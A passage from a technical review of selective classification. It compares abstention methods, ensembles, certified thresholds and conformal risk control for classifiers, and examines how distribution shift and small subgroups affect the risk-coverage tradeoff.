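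A selector can keep its advantage if it has information that the classifier never received. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a network trained elsewhere to read X-rays. The hospital also has the patient's history and the doctor's observations, so it may recognise errors that no model could find from the X-ray alone. A second network with different training can also supply new information.

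### Checking answers against a memory of examples

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory-based method that uses a second network in this way and requires no training. It is meant for systems that produce text about images, including captions. These systems have no fixed list of classes, and so no ordinary MSP.

The second network, such as CLIP or SigLIP, turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. The simplest score is the similarity between the photograph's vector and the vector of the first network's answer. Wrong answers should usually get low scores, but the similarities are noisy, and a value that indicates a good match for one subject may indicate a poor one for another.

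Sarkar and colleagues correct for both problems with a memory of about 15 million captioned images:

1. The method finds the images or captions in memory that are closest to the new photograph.
2. It averages the vectors of their captions, giving closer matches more weight. This average is less noisy than a single vector.
3. It compares the average with the system's answer and with alternatives, and scores the answer relative to them. In classification, the alternatives are the other classes. For a caption, the method creates them by replacing nouns, for instance "dog" with "cat".

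The memory reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 0.074 to 0.063 on photographs of flowers, from 0.169 to 0.114 on pets, and from 0.136 to 0.109 on captions for a standard set of photographs. AURC averages risk over all coverages, so these reductions don't show what share of inputs a system could answer at 1% risk.

The method also had a lower AURC than Learning from Your Peers on every dataset, for example 0.063 compared with 0.216 on flowers. AURC also depends on accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better ranking. According to the paper, BLIP-2 produced all the answers in this comparison, but the same figures for the memory method on flowers appear in its main experiments with SigLIP as the classifier.

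The contents of the memory matter too. With a memory containing only flower photographs, the AURC on pets was 0.228, worse than the 0.169 without a memory. For chest X-rays, a general memory brought little or no consistent improvement, while a memory of X-rays reduced the AURC by about half on one measure of caption quality. A hospital would therefore need a collection of images similar to its own, but it would not have to train a new model on them.

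## Training the classifier to abstain, and averaging several classifiers

Unlike adding a selector after training, two other approaches change the classifier itself. One trains the classifier to abstain while it learns to answer, and the other trains several classifiers separately and averages their outputs. Averaging has stronger evidence but multiplies the computation required. Both approaches still leave large coverage gaps at 1% risk on difficult datasets.

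### SelectiveNet

Cortes and others proposed in 2016 learning a classifier and its rejection rule together. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks in *SelectiveNet* (2019). They compare it to an exam in which students choose five of ten questions. A student who knows this in advance can study only the five easiest topics.

SelectiveNet has one shared body and three output layers. The first predicts the class. The second produces g(x), a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the confidence score. The third also predicts the class, but only during training. The developer chooses a target coverage c. If ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss on training example i and ḡ is the average of g, the network minimises

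L = ½ × [R + 32 × max(0, c − ḡ)²] + ½ × (average loss of the third output layer),

where R = (ℓ₁g(x₁) + … + ℓₙg(xₙ)) / (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)).

R is the average loss weighted by g. Its derivative with respect to g(xᵢ) is (ℓᵢ − R) divided by the sum of all the g values, so training lowers g on examples whose loss is above R and raises it on the rest. Without the squared term, the network could set g close to zero on everything except a few easy examples. If the target coverage is 80% and ḡ is only 70%, this term adds 32 × 0.01, or 0.32. The third output layer makes the shared body learn from every example, so that the network doesn't settle on a subset of the training data before it has learned useful features.

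Once trained, the system answers when g(x) passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the test images, so Geifman and El-Yaniv set the threshold on a separate unlabelled sample. The table compares the system's risk on CIFAR-10 with that of an ordinary network ranked by maximum softmax probability (MSP).

| Coverage | Risk, SelectiveNet | Risk, ordinary network with MSP |
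|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

At 1% risk, interpolating between the published points gives a coverage of about 81% for SelectiveNet and 79% for the MSP. The ordinary network was 93.2% accurate, so its ideal coverage was 94.2%. SelectiveNet therefore closed about two points of a 15-point gap, and it required training a separate network for each target coverage.

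### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid this retraining. They add one output for abstaining and treat the softmax values as the stakes of a gambler, who bets part of the money on the classes and keeps the rest in reserve. The correct class pays o times its stake, and the reserve keeps its value. If y is the correct class, the loss is

L = −log(o × p_y + p_reserve).

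Suppose o is 2 and the grocery classifier assigns 0.6 to soup, 0.1 each to cereal and detergent, and 0.2 to the reserve. The second row of the table shows the reserve divided among the three classes in proportion to their stakes.

| Stakes on soup, cereal, detergent and reserve | Loss if soup is correct | Loss if cereal is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | −log 1.4 = −0.336 | −log 0.4 = 0.916 |
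| 0.75, 0.125, 0.125, 0 | −log 1.5 = −0.405 | −log 0.25 = 1.386 |

The reserve raises the loss by 0.069 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.470 when the answer is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if more than about 13% of such answers are wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that with no reserve, the loss equals cross-entropy up to a constant. Liu and colleagues prove that o must lie between 1 and the number of classes. The best strategy is to reserve everything if o is below 1 and nothing if o is above the number of classes.

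The system abstains when the reserve exceeds a threshold. The loss contains no target coverage, so the same network can serve every coverage.

Using the reserve as a score has a weakness, which appears when one calculates the best stakes for known probabilities. With o = 2, a gambler who gives soup a probability p above one half should stake 2p − 1 on soup and reserve 2(1 − p). The reserve then ranks inputs in the same order as p. With o above 2, this can fail. Suppose there are ten classes and o is 2.6:

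| True probabilities | Best stakes | Reserve | Largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup 0.9, the rest spread evenly | 0.84 on soup | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Soup 0.5, cereal 0.5 | 0.5 on each | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, betting half the money on each class returns 1.3 whichever class wins, so there is no reason to keep any in reserve. Ranking answers by the reserve therefore places a coin flip above an answer that is right 90% of the time. Ranking them by the largest stake, which is the MSP over the ordinary classes, gives the correct order.

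Values above 2 are common in practice. Ding, Cao and Luo (2023), in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*, tuned o on held-out data and chose 2.2 for CIFAR-10, 2.6 for house numbers and 4.6 for CIFAR-100. A trained network does not have access to the true probabilities, so the calculation shows what the loss rewards but not how often real networks make this mistake.

### Self-adaptive training

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds an output for abstaining, but uses the network's own predictions to decide which training examples should go there. Each example has a target t for its labelled class, which starts at 1. After an initial period, the method updates t on every pass through the data, typically to 0.99t + 0.01p_y, where p_y is the network's current probability for the label. The loss is

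L = −t log p_y − (1 − t) log p_abstain.

For a fixed t, the loss is lowest when p_y equals t and the abstention output equals 1 − t. Suppose a photograph of soup is mislabelled as cereal, and the network gives cereal a probability of 0.1 on every pass. After 100 updates, t is 0.43, so the loss is lowest when the abstention output is 0.57. For an easy example, p_y stays near 1 and the loss stays close to ordinary cross-entropy. The abstention output is again the score, and the classifier rejects the examples with the highest values first.

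The targets can be used to find wrong labels. Ding and colleagues inspected the 0.1% of training images with the lowest t. All 73 of the house-number images had wrong labels, compared with one of the 50 from CIFAR-10. But if a network memorises a wrong label before the updates begin, t stays near 1 and the example looks easy.

### The gains beside the ideal

In *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024) compared the three methods with their own, ReVaR, on ImageNet. ReVaR trains a second network to weight the classifier's training examples, then uses the weight that network would give a new image as a measure of uncertainty. The last column of the table shows the coverage that a perfect ranking would allow at the risk each method had at 40% coverage.

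| Method | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy at 40% coverage | Ideal coverage at the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 75.02% | 95.19% | 78.8% |
| Deep Gamblers | 75.44% | 95.27% | 79.2% |
| Self-adaptive training | 75.31% | 95.34% | 79.0% |
| ReVaR | 75.21% | 96.22% | 78.2% |

Every method classified about half as many images as a perfect ranking would have allowed. The three older methods differed by only 0.15 points in accuracy at 40% coverage.

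Jain and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over all coverages, which is one minus the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). On ImageNet, this average was 86.2% with the MSP, 86.8% with SelectiveNet, 86.9% with Deep Gamblers and 87.1% with self-adaptive training. A classifier with 75.3% accuracy that ranked its predictions perfectly would score 96.7%. Training for abstention therefore closed less than one point of the roughly ten-point gap between the MSP and a perfect ranking.

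Even this may overstate the benefit, because the MSP baseline looks weak. The ResNet-50 that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested in 2017 was about as accurate as the classifiers in the newer comparison, and with the plain MSP it answered 65% of ImageNet images at a 10% risk limit. All four methods in the newer comparison exceeded 12% risk at 60% coverage. The studies differ in training and possibly in test images, so this doesn't prove that the MSP is better, but it makes a gain over the MSP within one study weak evidence of progress.

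### Discarding the learned score

Feng and others challenged these methods more directly in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023). They trained networks with the methods, then ignored the learned abstention score and ranked the answers by MSP. This worked better than the learned score, so they concluded that the methods' advantage came from a better classifier. Liu and colleagues had already suggested that the core of Deep Gamblers was the better internal representation its loss produced, rather than the rejection score.

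Feng and others also proposed adding the average entropy of the softmax values to the loss. Entropy is high when a prediction is spread over many classes, so this term penalises such predictions. According to Pugnana and colleagues, this was meant to stop the extra abstention class from making the network overfit to easy examples.

Results from Ding and colleagues support the doubts about learned scores. They compared single networks on three image datasets and three text datasets. On five of the six, an ordinary network with the MSP had a lower AURC than both Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.079 for the ordinary network, 0.093 for Deep Gamblers and 0.081 for self-adaptive training. On the house-number dataset, self-adaptive training reduced the AURC from 0.0047 to 0.0035. Ding and colleagues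 suggest that this is because the dataset has many wrong labels, which self-adaptive training tolerates well.

Jain and colleagues reply that a learned score can still beat the MSP. Their networks had to recognise advanced diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained the networks on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, taken in India with different equipment.

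| Method | Score | Entropy term | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | Learned | No | 86.3% | 88.4% |
| SelectiveNet | MSP | Yes | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| Self-adaptive training | Learned | No | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| Self-adaptive training | MSP | Yes | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| ReVaR | Learned | No | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| ReVaR | Learned | Yes | 86.2% | 92.5% |

Feng and others added an entropy term and ranked images by maximum softmax probability (MSP) instead of a learned score. Together, these changes raised accuracy at 40% coverage by 1.3 points for SelectiveNet and 1.1 points for self-adaptive training. Accuracy on all images barely changed, so their ranking must have improved. But the entropy term alone added 1.1 points for ReVaR, which kept its learned score, so these results don't establish that switching to the MSP helped the other two methods.

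In a separate test on the same photographs, Jain and colleagues kept the ReVaR classifier and changed only the score, and the learned score did better than the classifier's softmax output. ReVaR's second network is trained on held-out images, and the selectors for visual question answering also did best when they were trained on errors from questions the classifier had not seen in training. Learned scores therefore seem to fail mainly when they are trained on examples the classifier has already fitted.

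### SYNC

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, make the same diagnosis for SelectiveNet. Its g(x) depends on which training examples have a high loss, but a large network can approach 100% accuracy on its training data. Every ℓᵢ in the formula for R is then close to zero, and so is the difference ℓᵢ − R, which determines where training lowers g. Mishra and colleagues found ImageNet photographs for which g was high even though several classes had similar softmax values.

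Their remedy adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that pulls the two scores together:

μ × (g(x) − MSP^γ)².

The constant μ sets the strength of the term. The exponent γ spreads out high scores. With γ = 10, for example, an MSP of 0.99 becomes 0.90, and one of 0.9 becomes 0.35. This gives g a clearer difference to learn without changing the order of the MSPs.

Mishra and colleagues report better selective performance than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But the new term's contribution is limited, because if g matched its target exactly on new photographs, it would rank them just as the MSP does. The MSPs on fitted training examples are also close to 1, so they contain little information about which new photographs will be difficult. Any gain over the MSP must come from the other parts of the loss or from changes to the classifier,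 which the new term also trains.

They also object to Feng and others' approach, arguing that without calibration the MSP overstates the chance of being right, so the system accepts answers it should reject. This overstatement would matter with a fixed threshold such as 0.5, but not with one set on held-out data.

### A benchmark of 18 methods

No earlier comparison had included more than seven methods or ten datasets. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets, including SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training, ensembles, and the variants by Feng and others. They measured five properties, among them each method's error rate on the inputs it answered, whether it kept to its target coverage, and how it treated unfamiliar inputs.

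No method was best overall, and most differences were not statistically significant. The best choice depended on which property mattered most. The benchmark fixes the coverage and compares error rates, so it could miss differences in coverage at 1% risk. Its results are still good evidence against choosing an abstention method based on its ranking first on a handful of image datasets.

### Why averaging reorders answers

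A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network. Each starts from different random constants and sees the training examples in a different order. The ensemble averages their softmax values, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as its score. Suppose three networks classify two photographs:

| Photograph | Softmax value for soup, network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
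|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Network 1 alone ranks B above A. The average reverses the order because the other networks assign low confidence to B. If "soup" is the wrong label for B, network 1 makes a confident error that the ensemble avoids.

The average probability that several networks give a class can be close to 1 only if nearly all of them give it a high probability. For the average of M networks to reach t, each must give the class a probability of at least 1 − M(1 − t), because the others can contribute at most 1 each. For five networks to average 0.99, each must give at least 0.95.

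Ding and colleagues use this to prove that an ensemble has a lower risk than any of its members at every coverage below some positive level. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Inputs are of two kinds. On definite inputs, all members give the same softmax values. On ambiguous inputs, the values vary between members, with a joint probability density that never becomes infinite.
- Among answers with scores near 1, each member is wrong more often on ambiguous inputs than on definite ones.
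- Each member gives scores near 1 to some inputs of both kinds.

Under these assumptions, the share of ambiguous inputs that the ensemble scores at t or higher is at most a constant times (1 − t)^M. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly halves the share that passes for a single network, but it lowers the upper limit for a five-member ensemble (M = 5) by a factor of 32. Definite inputs keep their scores because all members score them equally. The ensemble therefore accepts almost only definite inputs when the threshold is close to 1.

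The first assumption is an idealisation, since separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same values. To test whether it was reasonable, Ding and colleagues ranked test inputs by how much five networks disagreed. On all six datasets, averaging the networks only on the half with the most disagreement gave almost the same risk-coverage curve as the full ensemble, while averaging only on the other half gave almost the same curve as a single network.

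The theorem doesn't specify how far up the coverage scale the advantage extends. In the experiments, the ensemble had a lower risk than the single network at every coverage on five datasets. The exception was MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two passages mean the same thing. The single network did slightly better there at coverages around 30% and 90%, but the test set had only about 400 examples.

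Averaging cannot remove errors that all members share. If every network has learned to classify red packages as soup, a red package of detergent gets a high score from all of them, and so from the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's risk fell to 0.11% at 60% coverage and then stayed between 0.10% and 0.13% as coverage was reduced to 10%. The simplified model of confident errors predicts this pattern, although some of the remaining errors may be faulty labels.

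### Ensembles and the ideal

Ding and colleagues also built ensembles from networks trained with Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training. They measured risk at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on. The table gives the highest of these coverages with a risk of at most 1%, so the actual coverage could be up to ten points higher. The QNLI task is to decide whether a paragraph answers a question, and the MNLI task is to decide how two sentences are logically related.

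| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Deep Gamblers ensemble | Self-adaptive ensemble | Ideal coverage, ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95.6% |
| QNLI | 40% | 40% | 30% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | None | 20% | 76.1% |
| MNLI | 10% | None | 10% | 85.8% |

The ordinary ensemble did at least as well as the others on every dataset in the table, but its gap was more than 35 points on CIFAR-100 and more than 65 on MNLI. The Deep Gamblers ensemble exceeded 1% risk even at 10% coverage on these two datasets, which also had the highest values of o, 4.6 and 2.8. This fits the calculation in which a high o leads to a small reserve on coin-flip inputs. But these are also the two least accurate ensembles in the table, so the difficulty of the tasks may explain the result.

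At a risk limit of 0.1%, self-adaptive training looks better. Its CIFAR-10 ensemble made no errors at 20% coverage, while the ordinary ensemble had a risk of 0.12%. But the difference is about two errors among 1,600 images, which is too small to show which method is better.

### Better answers or better ranking?

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so its lower risk might come entirely from that accuracy. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing an ensemble of four VGG-16 networks with a single wider VGG-16 that had about as many parameters as the four together. The two had similar error rates when they answered every CIFAR-10 image, but at low coverage the wide network made significantly more errors than the ensemble.

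| Classifier | AURC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One ordinary VGG-16 | 0.0070 |
| One wide VGG-16 | 0.0089 |
| Ensemble of four ordinary VGG-16s | 0.0049 |

Since accuracy was about the same, most of the difference between the last two rows must come from ranking. The wide network even had a worse AURC than the ordinary one. This is strong evidence against the objection for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but we cannot tell from one comparison how much ranking contributes elsewhere. Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 results do not show this either, because their ensembles may also have been more accurate than the single networks.

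### Cost, and ensembles from one training run

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one network, both to train and to run. Jain and colleagues put the increase in training passes at only 30% for SelectiveNet and 20% for self-adaptive training. In tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 20 networks, adding networks kept lowering the AURC, but each additional one helped less. Distilling the ensemble into one network can reduce the computation needed to run it, but the ensemble still has to be trained first.

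Using checkpoints, copies of a network saved during one training run, takes less computation than training several networks. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a method by Rabanser and others (2022) that runs a new input through the checkpoints and measures how much their predictions disagree with the final one. If the network classified a package as cereal for most of its training and switched to soup near the end, "soup" gets a low score. The final network still gives the answer, so any gain in coverage comes from ranking the inputs better. The system has to store the checkpoints and run them on every input, so answering can take as much computation as with an ordinary ensemble. Checkpoints also share their starting weights and much of their training history, which may make them more likely than separately trained networks to agree on the same error.

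## Choosing a threshold that holds the risk

Researchers usually measure coverage at a given risk by using a test set's labels to find the best threshold. An operator has to choose the threshold before the system runs on real inputs, and may never learn which answers were right.

The operator can choose a threshold on held-out labelled examples, but the research procedure is too optimistic for this purpose. Suppose the operator takes the lowest threshold at which at most 1% of the answers given on the held-out examples are wrong. The error rate in a sample varies around the true risk, and this rule favours thresholds where it happens to be lower. The true risk will therefore exceed 1% about half the time or more.

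### A threshold with a guarantee

The algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017 adds a safety margin. The user names a target risk and a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. Given m labelled examples that the network did not train on, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the examples, records each score and whether the answer was right, and sorts the examples by score.
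2. It sets the threshold at the middle of the sorted list and counts the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. It calculates an upper limit b on the true risk. This is the risk at which k or fewer errors among n answers would have a probability of only δ′: the sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ equals δ′, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n answers.
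4. If b is below the target, it moves the threshold halfway towards the least confident end of the remaining range, so that the system answers more. Otherwise it moves halfway towards the most confident end.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until nothing remains to search, which takes about log₂ m rounds, and returns the threshold with its upper limit.

Each round adds a chance of error from an unrepresentative sample, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of rounds. The halving search assumes that risk falls fairly steadily as the threshold rises. If risk goes up and down instead, the search can end at a threshold with lower coverage than the best available.

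On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a top-5 error of 2% with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. An answer is right by the top-5 measure if the correct class is among the network's five most probable. Naming the class outright is much harder, and their ResNet-50 reached 26% coverage on that test at the same target.

The 99.9% confidence level refers to the random draw of the held-out examples. If a thousand developers each drew their own sample and ran the algorithm, at most about one should end up with a true risk above the target.

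### The price in labelled examples

The simplest case is a threshold fixed in advance and a sample without errors. If the true risk were 1% or more, the probability of n right answers in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299 and below 0.1% at n = 688. Certifying a risk of 1% therefore takes at least 299 accepted examples at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%. Errors in the sample raise the price:

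| Errors among the accepted examples | Examples needed, 95% confidence | Examples needed, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 | 473 | 920 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,119 |
| 10 | about 1,700 | about 2,400 |

Even a good system, with a true risk of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires 299 correct answers in a row. For the system to pass at 95% confidence nine times out of ten, the test would need about 2,500 accepted examples.

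The 688 examples must all be accepted ones, so a system that answers 10% of its inputs needs about ten times as many labelled examples. Searching for the threshold requires more still. With 5,000 held-out examples, the algorithm takes 13 rounds, and dividing δ by 13 raises the number of accepted examples needed from 688 to 943.

An experiment with language models suggests what can happen without this division. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice science questions, most with four options. A model choosing among fixed options works as a classifier, and the score they used ranks its answers in the same order as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the options. They split the questions in half at random 500 times, each time choosing a threshold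 on one half and testing it on the other, with a target risk of 10% at 95% confidence.

The error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the trials, about twice the permitted 5%. A likely cause is that Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds and allowed each one the full 5% chance of failure. They instead blame the small number of held-out questions, about 586, for making the upper limit loose, but that is less likely because this type of limit is conservative at any sample size. The test halves were also small, so the error rate there could exceed 10% by chance even when the true risk did not.

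### A guarantee cannot repair the ranking

A threshold only selects a point on a risk-coverage curve that the classifier and its score have already fixed. In the simplified model of confident errors, a classifier with 80% accuracy cannot get below a risk of 1.23% if 5% of its errors score like correct answers. If the target risk is 1%, a valid procedure will nearly always find no threshold that qualifies, in which case the guarantee still holds but the system answers nothing.

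The three language models had the same guarantee and paid very different prices for it. The ideal coverages below follow from their accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Ideal coverage at 10% risk | Coverage with the chosen threshold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% | 97.1% | 84.9% | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 91.6% | 69.5% | 22.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% | 86.3% | 29.4% | 56.9 |

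The safety margin accounts for part of each gap, since the average risk on the test questions was between 5% and 7%. Gemma's low coverage must be at least partly due to wrong answers that rank too high among its answers. Salem and colleagues attribute the low coverage to Gemma spreading probability thinly over the options, but they set the threshold on Gemma's own scores, so if all of these were low but in the right order, the threshold would be low too.

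Replacing Qwen3-4B's usual score with that of a linear probe, a very simple selector, reduced coverage from 84.9% to 5.0%. The model's answers and the target risk were the same in both cases.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and others, makes a weaker promise and needs less data. It promises that the loss on a new input will be at most α on average, where the average covers both the new input and the draw of the held-out examples. A developer with an unlucky draw can still end up with a system whose risk is permanently above α. (Salem and colleagues use the same name for their own procedure, but it aims at a high-probability guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.)

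The method assumes that the held-out examples and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. It also assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The operator picks the least cautious setting at which the total loss on n held-out examples is at most (n + 1)α − 1. For α = 1%, 99 examples without a loss are enough, compared with the 299 needed for 95% confidence.

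The second assumption can fail when a system abstains, because the error rate among the answers it gives can rise with a stricter threshold, as it did for the ten grocery photographs. An operator can avoid this by counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a correct answer or an abstention as 0. But this limits errors as a share of all inputs, as Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama do, so the error rate among the answers given can be much higher.

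*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the system answer with a set of labels. A first threshold determines which inputs the system accepts and guarantees a minimum coverage. A second determines how many labels to include, so the system might label an accepted photograph "soup or cereal". The loss, which might be 1 if the correct label is missing from the set and 0 otherwise, never increases as the set grows. The method guarantees an average loss of at most α among the accepted inputs.

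Selecting inputs can break exchangeability if only the held-out examples determine the first threshold. The exact version of the method therefore also uses the new input to set this threshold, so the system has to recalculate it for each new input. A faster version reuses one threshold, but its guarantee holds with high probability rather than exactly.

Xu and colleagues also give a version of the counting rule that allows slightly too much loss. It rounds (m + 1)α up to a whole number before subtracting 1, where m is the number of accepted held-out examples. With m = 100 and α = 1%, this version allows a total loss of 1, so the average loss on a new input can reach 2/101, or almost 2%. Without the rounding, the rule would allow a total loss of only 0.01.

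Predicting sets of labels doesn't close the coverage gap for anyone who needs a single answer. A set that lists every class always has zero loss, so a weak classifier can meet both guarantees with sets too large to be useful.

### When the inputs change

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the inputs in use resemble the held-out examples. Under distribution shift, the risk can exceed its target even if the ranking is as good as before. Suppose a system accepts easy photographs with a risk of 0.5% and hard ones with a risk of 3%. If 80% of the accepted photographs are easy, the overall risk is 1%. If only 50% are easy, the risk rises to 1.75%. A stricter threshold might bring it back to 1%, but the operator needs new labels to check.

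Salem and colleagues created this kind of shift deliberately by setting a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing it on a mix that was half hard and 17% easy. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of the trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 32% and Gemma-3-4B in 15%. The researchers had defined difficulty by each model's own score, which could itself have caused the failures. When they used another model's score instead, the three models exceeded the limit in 31%, 36% and 39% of the trials, respectively.

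Changing the prompt did more damage than changing the questions. With a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps, Qwen3-4B's risk at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage was then 36.0%, compared with 86.9% under the original prompt.

An outdated threshold can also be too strict. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the science questions with a threshold set on a harder test, and 70.4% with one set on 500 science questions. When only 25 science questions were used to set the threshold, the model could answer none, because certifying a 10% risk at 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted examples.

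The ranking can also get worse. Rabanser and Papernot illustrate this with the two interlocking crescents, rotating the test points by 30 degrees while the classifier's boundary stays fixed. The rotation can carry a point far across the boundary, where the classifier is wrong and highly confident.

They found larger gaps on real images too. CIFAR-10C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below its ideal. The same happened on Camelyon17, a collection of images for detecting cancer, when the test images came from a different hospital. These curves do not prove that the ranking got worse, because shift also lowers accuracy. Shift cannot worsen the ranking of a random score, yet that score's shortfall at low coverage still grows, because it equals the overall error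 rate. The visual question answering results are clearer evidence, since adding some unfamiliar questions removed most of the coverage at 1% risk but hardly lowered accuracy.

A different score can help. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) tested several scores on EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. They added corrupted ImageNet photographs, photographs of things outside the thousand classes, or both. The table gives the average risk over all coverages up to 10%, so it describes only the most confident answers.

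| Test images | MSP | Lead of the largest logit over the second | Distance to nearest training examples | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.2% | 0.16% | 0.99% | 5.5% |
| With corrupted images | 4.5% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| With unfamiliar classes | 13.1% | 1.04% | 1.2% | 21.1% |
| With both | 5.2% | 0.34% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Unfamiliar photographs made up about a quarter of the images in the third row but under 2% in the fourth, where corrupted copies outnumbered all other images. In the third row, the risk under the MSP rose again as coverage approached zero, almost to the error rate for all images. The largest logit, which other researchers had proposed for detecting unfamiliar images, did even worse.

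The lead over the second logit had the lowest risk in every row, but it also helped a lot on ordinary ImageNet images, so much of the gain comes from correcting a poor confidence score. It brought no such gain elsewhere. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, the average risk with pictures from new locations mixed in was 1.8% for the lead and 1.4% for the MSP. On Amazon reviews by new customers, the risk was about 1.9% for both scores.

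Liang and colleagues measured risk directly on the shifted test sets and left the choice of threshold to later work. An operator who set a threshold on ordinary ImageNet photographs could still exceed the risk limit on corrupted ones, whichever score the system used.

### Averages that hide a group

A risk of 1% over all answers can also be much higher within a small group. If a group receives 5% of the answers and 10% of these are wrong, the overall risk is still 1% as long as the risk for everyone else is about 0.5%.

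A stricter threshold may not protect such a group. As the result by Jones and colleagues implies, it can even raise the group's risk if the classifier is right on fewer than half of the group's inputs. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on most people but only 40% accurate on a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. If the margins in both populations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 has this effect:

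| Population | Risk when answering everything | Risk at the threshold | Coverage at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 5% | 0.5% | 74% |
| The small group | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Everyone | 5.6% | 0.9% | 74% |

The system meets a 1% limit overall, but more than two thirds of its answers for the small group are wrong. Jones and colleagues found the same tendency in the worst group of the hair-colour network they tested.

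An operator who knows the groups can set a threshold for each. This takes far more data, because each group needs its own accepted examples and the groups' chances of failure must add up to no more than the total allowed. To certify 1% risk in each of ten groups at 95% confidence overall, an operator needs at least 528 accepted examples per group, all classified correctly, or 5,280 in total, compared with 299 for a single threshold.

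Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, with all inputs at the top and smaller groups below. The system first compares an input's score with the threshold for the smallest group that contains the input. If the score is too low, the system moves to the next larger group, and it abstains if the score is too low for every group. For the science questions, the groups were three levels of difficulty.

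| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Average risk, one threshold | Average risk, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

With group thresholds, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded the 10% limit in 500 trials, but they lost 37 and 22 points of coverage. For Qwen3-4B, about 11 of these points came from dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among the tree's five nodes. Much of the rest is expected, because with separate limits, very safe answers in one group cannot offset riskier ones in another. The best possible score gains coverage through this offsetting under a single limit.

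The experiment is weak evidence that the method protects particular groups of people. The difficulty levels were thirds of the model's own scores, so "hard" meant only that the model was unsure. On a test with real subject groups, the models answered almost nothing at a 10% risk limit. The proof also limits only the average risk of the answers given at each level of the tree. An input that fails its own group's threshold can still pass the threshold at the top of the tree, where a hard group's errors are averaged with those on easier inputs.

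### Separate limits for each class

Errors can also concentrate in one class. If 1% of patients are ill, a system that classifies everyone as healthy has a risk of 1% at full coverage and misses every ill patient.

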